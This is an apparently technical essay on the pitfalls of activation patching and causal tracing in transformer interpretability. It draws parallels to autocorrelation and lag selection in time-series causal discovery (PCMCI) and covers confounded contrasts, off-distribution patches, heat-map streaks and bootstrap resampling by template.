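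Zhang and Nanda recommended token swaps and the logit difference. In 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda largely agreed, but advised using several metrics, which adds little computation once the patched run is complete. They reported that Gaussian noise had fallen out of use, partly because a slightly lower noise level can let the model recover the right answer by itself. Later work has qualified Zhang and Nanda's argument that, because both prompts are ordinary text, token swaps avoid unnatural activations. A patched run combines activations from the two prompts, and the model may never produce that combination on any single prompt.

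### A contrast that changes two properties

The results also depend on which token is swapped. Zhang and Nanda's swaps at S2 missed most of the name movers, whereas changing the names at S1 and IO revealed all three with almost every method. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the two contrasts trace different information. The swap at S2 is also confounded because it changes both the name of the indirect object and its place in the order. In the shops sentence, the answer changes from "Mary", the second name, to "John", the first.

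Suppose a researcher copies the vector at END from the corrupted run into the clean run, and the model switches to "John". The patch did cause the switch, but the vector could carry either the name "John" or an instruction to copy the first name. The researcher can distinguish these possibilities by using other donor prompts to supply the replacement vector.

| Donor prompt (names only) | Donor's answer | Output if END carries the name | Output if END carries the order |
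|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | John | John |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | Mary | John |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Bob | Mary |

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, uses the contrast in the second row. Patching the whole residual stream at END after layer 8 lowered the logit difference by 123.6 per cent on average, and the model chose the repeated name in 54.8 per cent of cases. So END carries information about the order at this layer. The recovery score would not work for this contrast because both prompts have the same answer, so its denominator is close to zero.

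The content of END changes in later layers. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trained a single direction in the residual stream to transfer the order of the names. Patching along this direction succeeded in about 70 per cent of cases after layer 8, 44 per cent after layer 9 and 4 per cent after layer 10. Patching the whole stream to transfer the answer's name succeeded in none of the cases after layer 8, 14 per cent after layer 9 and 85 per cent after layer 10. A heat map from the swap at S2 has high scores at END throughout these layers, so it does not show that the model has replaced information about the order of the names with a name.

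Closer matching between prompts removes some confounds but not all. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied whether models that process speech use intonation and emotional tone. They paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same or nearly the same words in different ways, which largely rules out voice and wording as explanations. Patching a late layer at the answer position shifted the output towards the donor's category. They describe this as a directional bias rather than a selective restoration of the right answer. A patched vector that carried only the answer "question" could have the same effect as one that carried a rising intonation.

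### Keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly

Researchers often discard prompts that the model gets wrong, since noising cannot break an answer that is already wrong. The remaining measurements are correct, but their average describes only the prompts the model gets right. Suppose a model has two routes, A and B, and either is enough for the right answer. Each works on a random half of prompts, independently of the other, so the model answers three quarters of the prompts correctly. Noising A breaks the answer where only A works, which is a quarter of all prompts but a third of the correctly answered ones. The selection also makes the routes look coordinated, because among the correctly answered prompts B works whenever A fails. Conditioning on X in Runge's example creates a false dependence between Y and U in the same way.

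Wessel (2026) met this problem in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a study of how models pick up a rule from examples. The prompts contain three-token patterns of arbitrary words that follow an ABA or ABB rule, and the model has to complete the last pattern. Earlier work had kept only prompt pairs where the model gave each correct answer a probability of at least 0.9. With fewer than four examples, Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B rarely reached that level even when they were right, so Wessel kept every pair where the model answered both prompts correctly.

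This looser filter is still selective. After one example, Gemma completes about 17 per cent of ABA prompts and 57 per cent of ABB prompts correctly. If these successes were independent, about one pair in ten would pass. The scores for individual heads therefore describe how the model handles prompts it gets right, which may differ from how it handles the others. In a related task with strings of letters, one comparison had no usable pairs after one example and only four after two. Wessel's later patching experiments, which measure accuracy, also include prompts that the model gets wrong.

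### Replacements the model would never produce

A donor prompt can be perfectly ordinary and the patched activation still be one that the model never produces. This happens easily when a researcher patches only part of a vector. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate it with a network that has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input, so y = x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise equally. The two inputs differ along this direction because of h₁, but the patch changes both units, moving the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the two patched units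 play no part in the normal computation. Replacing both units in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction encoding the order of the names in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP at END, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. Patching the trained direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching all the hidden units raised it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the decrease was only 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with decreases of 140.7, 123.6 and 127.5 per cent for the three corresponding patches. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones,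 which suggests that DAS can find one even when the MLP has learned nothing about names.

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion". They agree that such directions are common, but regard them as facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that h₃ in the small network would fail the test, even though it clearly carries the signal. Removing the part of h₃'s direction that the output weights map to zero lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. However, the output drops only because the remaining vector is shorter. Makelov and colleagues specify patching along the subspace it spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. h₃ now passes the test, but so does the misleading direction, because in a network with one output both reduce to the same direction. The small network therefore can't show whether the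 test works.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the metric is stronger. The 46.7 per cent decrease changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three with this effect would reliably change it. Wu and colleagues also object to experiments on factual recall that trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because such a direction may only insert the donor's answer.

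Wu and colleagues also had little success with the MLP (4 per cent), so neither study supports a circuit graph in which the order of the names passes through it. The MLP could still contain two signals that normally cancel. Patching the whole component would then miss them, and the no-cancellation assumption would fail. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because it would have to be true of almost every MLP that lies between two communicating components.

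*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is more general. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie in the disc, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which lies outside it. The paper proves that patching coordinates this way eventually produces activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

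Leaving the region can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. In another of their examples, a network with three hidden units assigns an input to class A if the units' total is positive. Natural inputs from class A activate one of the first two units, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one input from class B moves it to class A, but only by activating the third unit. The network's two class A vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), score 0.25 and 0.5, but their mean scores 0, so mean ablation can also mislead by inserting a value that the network processes differently from all the values averaged.

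Claims about a patch's effect on the output still hold if the patched activation diverges from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations diverge and testing them in several contexts. They also trained patches to stay close to averages of natural activations with the intended properties. In a synthetic task, this reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy, though they caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways.

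Patching a whole residual-stream vector avoids mixing coordinates but can still create a conflict between positions. If a researcher restores S2 at layer 5, the four later positions still hold what the first five layers computed from the corrupted S2. Later heads can read both the clean and the corrupted information, a conflict that Li and Janson count as spoofing.

### Moving a vector to another position

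Patching can also mislead when the donor and recipient positions have different indices. Suppose END carries the index of the name to copy, and the donor has two extra tokens at the start. "John" is then at position 4 in the donor, but position 4 in the shops sentence holds "Mary". A vector that led to "John" in the donor would lead to "Mary" after the patch. If END carries "first name" instead, this problem doesn't arise. A weak or reversed effect could therefore mean that the vector doesn't fit its new position, even if the component matters. Using prompts with matching token positions avoids this ambiguity.

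Wessel moved activations much further. Not counting any start marker, the final token is at position 63 in a prompt with ten examples, position 9 with one example and position 3 with none. The circuit has three groups of heads. Abstraction heads represent the roles of the tokens in each example, induction heads apply the rule, and retrieval heads fetch the answer. With no examples, the abstraction heads cannot be patched because the positions they write to do not exist. Patching the other two groups still raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 1 to 56 per cent, so the moved activations still carried useful information. With one example, patching all three groups gave 87.5 per cent, compared with 99 per cent when the model had ten examples in its prompt. Wessel suggests that the method missed some components that both rules use, but a mismatch of position or context could also explain the gap.

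The donor's context may also supply the answer. Wessel's matched donors share the recipient's final tokens, so they have the same answer, and the retrieval heads' output may already contain it. Patching these heads alone raised Gemma's one-example accuracy to 67 per cent. Wessel argues that inserting the answer would have raised it to 99 per cent, but a weak copy of the answer could raise it less.

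A shuffled-token donor is a better test because it follows the same rule with entirely different words, so it cannot supply the answer. Wessel reports this control for the induction heads, and another that patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The figures below are percentage accuracies on ABA prompts with one example.

| Model | No patch | Induction heads, matched donor | Induction heads, shuffled donor | All three groups, matched donor | Random heads |
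|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the induction heads work equally well with the matched or the shuffled donor, so what they carry does not depend on particular words. In Gemma, the shuffled donor produces 37.5 of the 54 points gained with the matched one (69 per cent), and in Qwen it produces about half of the matched gain, so the rest of the gain in these two models depends on the words. There is no such control for the retrieval heads or for all three groups together, so part of the gain in the fifth column may come from inserting the answer.

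Patching random heads shows the effect of patching heads with no known role in the task. In Gemma, this lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, so a comparison with the unpatched model understates the circuit's advantage over other heads. In Llama, it raises accuracy by 7 points, so part of the circuit's 35-point gain is not specific to the circuit. Matching the number of heads does not control for their layers or for how much the patch changes their outputs. Wessel controls for the size of the change in a separate experiment, which adds a single averaged vector to the residual stream of prompts without examples. This vector raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 per cent, while a random vector of the same length lowered it to zero.

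## Reading a heat map of layers and positions

When a researcher patches the residual stream at every layer and position, the bright cells of the heat map usually form streaks several layers long at a few positions. The stream carries information forward until some layer changes it, so a single step can produce many bright cells that look like a series of important steps. Autocorrelation causes the same difficulty in time series, where researchers have developed a method to deal with it.

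### Autocorrelation and PCMCI

Suppose that X keeps 90 per cent of its previous value at each step, and drives Y one step later:

X(t) = 0.9 X(t − 1) + noise

Y(t) = c X(t − 1) + noise

The only link between the two series is the effect of X on Y one step later, but because X changes slowly, Y also correlates with X at other lags. The correlation between Y(t) and X(t − k) is proportional to 0.9 to the power |k − 1|, so at a lag of five steps it is still 66 per cent as strong as at the true lag. It is 81 per cent as strong when X comes one step after Y, which looks like an effect of Y on X.

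Autocorrelation also makes chance correlations larger. If two unrelated series each keep 90 per cent of their previous value, 468 months of data are worth only about 49 independent months for judging whether they correlate. A test that treats all 468 months as independent will find too many links.

*Detecting and quantifying causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2019) includes a real example with 468 months of data. Surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures over British Columbia, but not the other way round. The raw data show correlations in both directions, including one of about 0.3 when the Pacific leads by two months. Conditioning on the past six months of both series removes the false link from British Columbia to the Pacific and reduces the true link to a partial correlation of about 0.1, which is still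 statistically significant.

Other variables might explain the remaining link, so a careful researcher would add them to the test. To see how much this weakens the test, Runge and colleagues added artificial variables that have no effect on British Columbia and recorded how often the test still found the true link.

| Variables added | Partial correlation | True link found |
|---|---|---|
| One, unrelated to the Pacific | 0.10 | 85% |
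| One, driven by the Pacific | 0.09 | 53% |
| The driven variable and six unrelated ones | 0.09 | 40% |

The variable driven by the Pacific contains information about the Pacific, so conditioning on it removes part of the signal. Conditioning on the six unrelated variables leaves the partial correlation at 0.09, but it requires the test to estimate more from the same 468 months.

Runge and colleagues' method, PCMCI, avoids conditioning on variables that don't help. For each variable, it starts with all past values as possible causes and discards those that show no correlation. It then discards those that become independent given the strongest remaining candidate, then given the two strongest, and so on. The few survivors are the variable's estimated parents. The second stage, the momentary conditional independence (MCI) test, keeps a link from X to Y at lag τ only if X(t − τ) and Y(t) remain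 dependent given

- the other parents of Y(t), and
- the parents of X(t − τ).

Conditioning on the parents of the effect removes links that come from common drivers and indirect paths. Conditioning on the parents of the lagged cause deals with autocorrelation. In the example above, the only parent of X(t − 1) is X(t − 2). Once X(t − 2) is fixed, X(t − 1) can vary only through the noise that entered at that step, so the test measures whether the new part of X reaches Y. In the Pacific example, PCMCI gives a partial correlation of about 0.10 and finds the link more than 80 per cent of the time, even with all seven extra variables.

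The test also makes links easier to compare. The six unrelated variables included three pairs with equally strong links but different amounts of autocorrelation. Conditioning on the whole past gave partial correlations of 0.15, 0.13 and 0.11, with the lowest value for the most autocorrelated pair. PCMCI gave about 0.14 for all three.

Autocorrelation can also make a causal link appear at the wrong lag. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, simulated series that keep 95 per cent of their previous value at each step. An older algorithm tested a true link with a lag of one step while conditioning on the cause's value two steps back. The cause's values at those two steps were so similar that the link seemed to disappear. Once the algorithm had dropped the true cause, the older value wrongly appeared to be the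 cause.

### Nine bright cells, two transfers

The same thing happens in the residual stream, and a small example without any noise shows how. A model has eight layers, and two prompts differ only in a fact at position q. In layer 3, a head copies the fact from q to a later position p. In layer 6, another head copies it from p to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Row 0 of the heat map is the embedding, and every other row is the stream after the layer with that number. Denoising one cell at a time gives these recovery scores:

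| Stream after layer | q | p | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding), 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map has nine bright cells, but the model transfers the fact only twice. The other bright cells show where the fact is stored until the next transfer. If the first head were in layer 1, the streak at q would shrink to one cell and the streak at p would grow to five, although the model would still make the same two transfers. A streak's length is therefore a poor measure of a position's importance.

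A cell can be dark even when the stream there contains the fact. Nothing erases the fact at q, so it is still there after layer 8 of the clean run. Patching q after layer 3 has no effect because the head that reads from q has already run. The informative parts of the map are the boundaries where one position goes dark and another lights up.

In real heat maps, the edges are more gradual. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) patches between prompts with original and swapped names and measures how strongly the model prefers the correct description. Restoring the name tokens gives a recovery of 0.93 at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, but this falls to 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20, and close to zero by layer 24. The high scores up to layer 15 mostly reflect information that remains at the name tokens, and the fall shows that it moves to later positions mainly between layers 15 and 20. *When Models Don't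 Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model compares numbers, looks instead at a position that receives information. Recovery from patching the last position rises from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20, the largest rise at any layer, so the study places the read-out there.

Averaging over prompts can make a sharp transfer look gradual. The average of 0.56 at layer 16 could mean that the transfer is about half finished on every prompt, or that it is complete on 44 per cent of prompts and has not begun on the others. Finding the layer where the value falls most steeply for each prompt would help to distinguish these cases, which imply different mechanisms.

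A streak may also end because a layer has replaced the information, even if no other position has read it. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) studies how vision transformers represent the distance of objects in an image. It swaps a single direction in the stream and measures how much of the change remains in later layers. After a swap at layer 8, 76 per cent remained one layer later and 18 per cent at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12 per cent remained one layer later. The study concludes that later layers partly overwrite the distance and compute it again from the rest of the stream.

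### Full recovery at every layer

In the eight-layer example, patching all three positions together would score 1 in every row whatever the mechanism, because it replaces everything that differs between the runs. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables, and restoring the full residual stream recovered about 100 per cent at every layer. The study describes this as consistent with a highly distributed representation, but a model that kept everything in one position would give the same result. Its patches of separate blocks are more informative. When the task is to multiply two numbers, the block with the corrupted number has the strongest effect in layers 0 to 4. The block for the answer has almost no effect at first but reaches about 100 per cent by layer 17.

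*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports a more puzzling case. The prompts in each pair ask the same question and differ only in the final token, which is the right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. Marín patched the stream from the run with the right answer into the other run. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery averaged about 1 or more at every depth, and 1.38 on one class of questions. In LLaMA-2 13B, it averaged close to 0, with a standard deviation of almost 1 between questions. A July 2026 revision excludes the StableLM-2 result because the code for that model matched stored activations to the wrong layers and so inserted nearly final information everywhere.

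That error may explain the scores above 1. However, a correct patch should score exactly 1 at every layer in this experiment. The causal mask keeps all earlier positions identical in the two runs, so the last position contains the whole difference between them, and replacing its stream at any layer, including the embedding, turns one run into the other. A patch that covered only earlier positions would score exactly 0. An average near 0 with such a large spread fits neither case, so the LLaMA-2 result also needs checking. Marín treats it as consistent with processing spread over many layers, but it is weak evidence for that view until it is checked. Researchers can test their patching code on cases like these, where the score must be exactly 0 or 1.

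### Patching what a component writes

A researcher can separate new information from persistence by patching a component's output instead of the whole stream, because this changes only what that component adds to the stream. In the eight-layer example, only two of the 24 attention outputs at the three positions score 1, so the heat map has one bright cell for each transfer. These are the output of layer 3 at p and the output of layer 6 at the last position.

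*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does both kinds of patching on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Patching each head separately picks out heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, which are Wang and colleagues' three name movers. Head 7 in layer 10 has a strongly negative score. *From Correlation to Cause* calls it a backup head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a negative name mover, which fits the score better.

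Patching outputs resembles the MCI test because both remove what a variable has inherited from its own past. PCMCI does this by conditioning on the parents of the lagged cause, and output patching does it by leaving the earlier stream in its corrupted state. The resemblance is limited because a time series receives new noise at each step, whereas a head's output depends entirely on the stream it reads. The head in layer 6 scores 1 although it only passes on what the head in layer 3 brought to p, so its score shows where the model wrote the fact but not where the fact came from.

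The MCI test also conditions on the other parents of the effect, which leaves only the direct link. By contrast, patching an output measures its effect on the answer through every later route, so isolating one connection requires path patching. A researcher could not run PCMCI on recorded activations instead, because a head's output cannot vary once the test has fixed all the head's inputs.

A single output can also be too small to matter alone. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* reports that writing one head's clean output into a corrupted stream has almost no effect. The study therefore restored the stream after layer 13 together with each head in layer 14, and used the restored stream alone as the baseline. The difference measures what the head adds when the rest of the run is mostly clean, which may differ from what it adds in a corrupted run.

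Some newer models don't have a single stream in which information persists. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of 781 million parameters with four parallel residual streams, which it mixes at every layer:

x(l + 1) = H_res x(l) + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x(l))

Here x(l) contains all four streams, F is the layer's computation, and the three H matrices control how the streams mix, feed into F and receive its output. The rows and columns of H_res each sum to 1, so mixing preserves the sum of the streams but not the content of each one. Information can therefore leave a stream without a head or MLP moving it, and a heat map of that stream can show little effect even though the information is still at the same position. The streams also carry overlapping information. After setting streams 0 and 2 to zero, Peng and colleagues undid 81 per cent of the damage on average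 by restoring stream 0 alone, and 75 per cent by restoring stream 2 alone.

### Causal tracing and layer windows

Much of the early evidence from such maps concerned factual recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a denoising method that adds random noise to a prompt's subject and then restores the original activations one at a time. For example, Meng and colleagues corrupted "The Space Needle" in a prompt about the city where it stands, to see which restored activations brought back "Seattle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

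Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the total. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects at the prompt's last token in late layers, which they considered unsurprising because restoring the final vector there must restore the answer. The effect at the subject's last token was new, and they traced it mainly to MLPs, whose outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

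The figures for MLPs and attention come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. Restoring a single layer's output had negligible effects, which Meng and colleagues took as a sign that the information builds up over several layers. To test what persistence contributes, they also restored the stream at one layer while holding the later MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. The lowest layers then lost their effect, while higher layers kept most of theirs. So the bright cells in the lowest layers depend on the later MLPs, while the restored states at higher layers already contain the result.

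The average map does not describe every prompt. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows". Averaging by role in the sentence puts these prompts in the same column as prompts where the last subject token matters.

A window of ten layers makes streaks longer. If only layer 17 mattered, all ten windows that include it would score highly, and the map would show a ten-layer streak. Windows also raise the peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several MLP layers at once to the sum of their separate effects, using the original noise and probability measure. The joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that the layers may jointly do something that none can do alone, or that a window stops corrupted information from passing between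 its layers. They recommend trying single layers first and reading a window's score as a joint effect of all its layers.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) still describes causal tracing as a central framework for interpretability. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reflects more recent doubt that facts have a compact location.

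### Localising a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues supported their account with a method they called ROME, which changes a single MLP layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer. If the traces show where the model stores a fact, edits should work best where the traces are strongest.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing effect at a layer predicts how well an edit there works. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and compared the tracing effect for each fact and layer with how far ROME raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions predicting edit success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6 per cent, and both together 94.8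 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for the traces to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more for the traces to explain, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, as in causal tracing.

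Information written at one layer persists into later layers, which may explain why tracing and editing can disagree. In the eight-layer example, only layer 3 writes the fact to p, but editing layer 4 or 5 to replace it with a different fact would change the answer just as well, because layer 6 reads whatever p then contains. Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. They still consider causal tracing informative about where a model carries information. Choosing the best place to change that information is a different problem, so the success or failure of an edit neither confirms nor refutes a localisation.

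### Cells and prompts that are not independent

Persistence also makes scores at adjacent layers correlated. Three bright cells at consecutive layers for position p come from one transfer, so they are not three independent confirmations of it. If a prompt gives an unusually high score at layer 4, it will probably do so at layer 5 as well.

This dependence can make a comparison between layers more precise. If the scores at two neighbouring layers vary equally across prompts and have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is less than a third of what it would be if they were independent. Two layers can therefore differ clearly even when their separate confidence intervals overlap, so a researcher looking for the layer where a transfer happens should calculate the difference for each prompt and then average those differences.

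Dependence between prompts usually makes results less certain. Prompts from one template share their syntax, their length and most of their words, so their scores tend to be similar. If n prompts come in groups of m per template, and scores within a template have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates for the indirect object task. With 100 prompts from each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,500 prompts would be worth about 72 independent ones, and an interval that ignored the templates would be between four and five times too narrow. Adding more names would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 15 / 0.2 = 75. Only more templates can raise it further. Meng and colleagues' facts also came from templates, such as "plays the sport of", which many athletes share.

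The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random, can take account of both kinds of dependence if it keeps related measurements together:

1. Draw templates at random with replacement, as many as there were originally.
2. For each template drawn, take all of its prompt pairs, with the complete heat map for each pair.
3. Calculate the average map again, along with any quantity of interest, such as the layer where recovery falls most steeply.
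4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Resampling whole maps preserves the dependence between cells. To make a claim about new names in the same templates, a researcher can keep the templates fixed and resample the prompt pairs within each. A claim about the task in general requires resampling the templates. The resulting interval is still rough if there are only a few templates, and with just one, the researcher cannot estimate how much the result depends on its wording.

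Several recent studies resample in this way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats each unique matched pair of prompts as one unit, however many times the pair is run. The eight prompts in the TransformerLens example would then count as four units, because they form pairs in which each prompt is the corrupted version of the other. When a condition has only one pair, the paper gives no interval for the uncertainty from sampling prompts. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which studies models' explanations of their own answers, makes several altered versions of each example. It resamples the original examples, because treating the versions as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

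Trials can also be grouped by position. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) pools 1,620,000 trials, but they involve only 90 ordered pairs of ten positions. The study reports intervals over trials and wider ones from resampling the ten positions together with all their pairs. Its main comparisons hold under both.

None of these intervals accounts for the researcher's choice of what to report. The brightest of 180 cells probably benefited from chance, so its score on the same prompts will tend to be too high. The intervals in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* do not include uncertainty about which heads to select. A second set of prompts gives a fairer estimate. *Deneb-Vritra* uses one for its name tokens, and recovery at layer 16 is 0.66 on the held-out prompts and 0.56 on those used for selection. At layer 15, where the streak is still flat,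 recovery is 0.86 on the held-out prompts and 0.90 on the selection prompts.

Researchers may also look at the results while an experiment is running and stop once an effect seems clear, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. They apply to the average of a bounded score over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. Recovery scores have no fixed bounds, so a researcher would first have to clip or rescale them. The researcher would also have to state whether the distribution covers the templates in hand or the whole task.

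## Choosing positions, distances and levels of aggregation

Researchers often leave out layers or positions, or merge neighbouring tokens, because a full heat map takes too much compute or their prompts differ in length. Time-series researchers face similar choices when they decide how far back to look and how often to measure, and a poor choice can change the causal graph they find.

### How far back to look

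A time-series graph covers delays only up to a maximum lag, which the researcher sets. Setting it too low can create false links as well as miss real ones. Suppose that X drives Y after three steps and Z after five, but the maximum lag is three. The value of Y two steps ago and the present value of Z both depend on X five steps ago, which is outside the range, so the test cannot condition on it. X then acts as a hidden common driver, even though the researcher recorded it, and the test finds a false link from Y to Z with a lag of two.

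A large maximum lag requires a lot of computation. With 10 variables and 20 lags, each variable has 200 candidate causes. Runge notes that the computation needed for a linear test that conditions on all of them grows with the square of their number. The extra conditions also weaken the test, as in the Pacific example.

*CEDAR* (Fesanghary, 2026) presents a method for short records that limits this problem by testing few conditions at a time. The method first removes the part of each variable that its own previous value predicts. For every ordered pair of variables, it then scores every lag up to the maximum, tests the promising lags from the highest score down, and keeps the first one that passes, so each pair gets at most one lag.

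In a transformer whose heads can read any earlier position, the longest possible lag is the distance back to the first token. Leaving out early positions does less harm in a patching study than in a time series. If X, Y and Z were positions in a prompt, patching Y would leave Z unchanged, so the false link from Y to Z would not appear, but the researcher would still miss both links from X.

### Skipped layers and merged tokens

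Measuring too rarely can reverse the arrows in a graph. In Runge's example, X drives Y, Y drives Z and Z drives X, each after one step. A researcher who records only every second step sees the effect of two links at a time. X affects Z through an unrecorded value of Y, Z affects Y through an unrecorded value of X, and Y affects X through an unrecorded value of Z. The estimated graph is therefore a loop in the opposite direction.

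The causal mask prevents such a reversal between individual positions, but not when the nodes of a graph are kinds of token. Suppose every layer moves information from each name to the next comma, from each comma to the next verb, and from each verb to the next name. Over two layers, names affect verbs, verbs affect commas, and commas affect names, as in the reversed loop. Names still affect commas over two layers too, because the residual stream keeps its earlier contents. A researcher who patches every second layer would find effects in both directions between every pair of kinds, and could not tell from them which way information moves in a single layer.

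Skipping layers can also hide an intermediate position. In the earlier eight-layer example, the fact moves from q to p in layer 3 and from p to the last position in layer 6. Patching the residual stream only after layers 2 and 6 shows an effect at q and then at the last position, which looks like a single direct transfer. Patching p has an effect after layers 3, 4 and 5, so testing at least every third layer will detect it. Runge similarly advises measuring time series at least as often as the shortest delay. Researchers don't know in advance how briefly information will stay at a position, which is a reason to test every layer.

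If the researcher tests every layer but leaves out position p, neither remaining position shows an effect after layers 3, 4 and 5. The two runs still end in different answers, so something that differs between them must lie at an untested position. Patching all the untested positions together would score 1 at those layers. This check takes one extra run per layer, though it can fail if the untested positions have opposing effects.

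Averaging over time causes a different error. Runge takes a chain in which X drives Y and Y drives Z, each after one step, and averages the series over pairs of steps. The averaged data show links within a single time step and a false direct link from X to Z. To remove the false link, a test would have to condition on the value of Y that carried the effect, but the data now contain only averages of two Y values.

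Merging tokens into a span has a similar effect. Suppose one head writes something into "Black" in the phrase "Black Plague", and a later head reads something else from "Plague". If the phrase is a single node, the graph shows a path through it even though nothing passes from one word to the other. If something did pass between them, the graph would not show it, because both words are in the same node.

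### Links without a fixed distance

Methods like CEDAR assume that a link has the same delay whenever it operates. Some attention heads fit this assumption, such as a previous token head, which attends to the position immediately before its own. For an induction head, the distance depends on the text, because the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

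Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, study a task that needs this second kind of head. Their prompts have the form "A B C D … A B C", and the model must continue with D. They also classified the heads of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, by where each head attends from the end of the prompt. Depending on the model, only 4 to 23 per cent of heads attended mainly to the previous token. Another 35 to 67 per cent attended mainly to the first token, so the distance they attend over grows with the prompt's length. The percentages depend on the thresholds for each label, but fixed-distance heads were a minority in every model.

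The distance also varies in the indirect object task. In the shops sentence, the name movers at END read from "Mary", 10 positions back. With the first two names in the other order, they read from 12 positions back. A graph that labels links by distance would split this link in two, each present in only half of the prompts. Labelling the ends by their roles, IO and END, gives a single link across all the prompts.

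Stationarity in a patching study should therefore mean that a link joins the same roles in every prompt, whatever the distance between them. Runge also relaxes the assumption for time series by defining it over a chosen set of times, such as winter months only. He suggests estimating a separate graph for each regime when the causal structure differs between them.

Fesanghary's test on the river Elbe shows how much this can matter. The data come from 12 gauging stations, with 11,688 time steps at three-hour intervals, and the true graph is a chain of 11 links running downstream. Delays change with the flow of the river, and rain can make readings at unconnected stations rise together. On the whole record, CEDAR found none of the true links and 14 false ones. Fesanghary then divided the record into periods of low, normal and high flow, with maximum lags of eight, five and three steps, and combined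 the three graphs. The combined graph had 10 of the 11 true links and three false ones. Because Fesanghary divided the record and changed the maximum lags at the same time, the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

Groups of prompts can differ in the same way. If a model uses one route for short sentences and another for long ones, a graph averaged over all the prompts will show both routes at reduced strength and may not match what the model does on any single prompt.

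### Scoring every link at once

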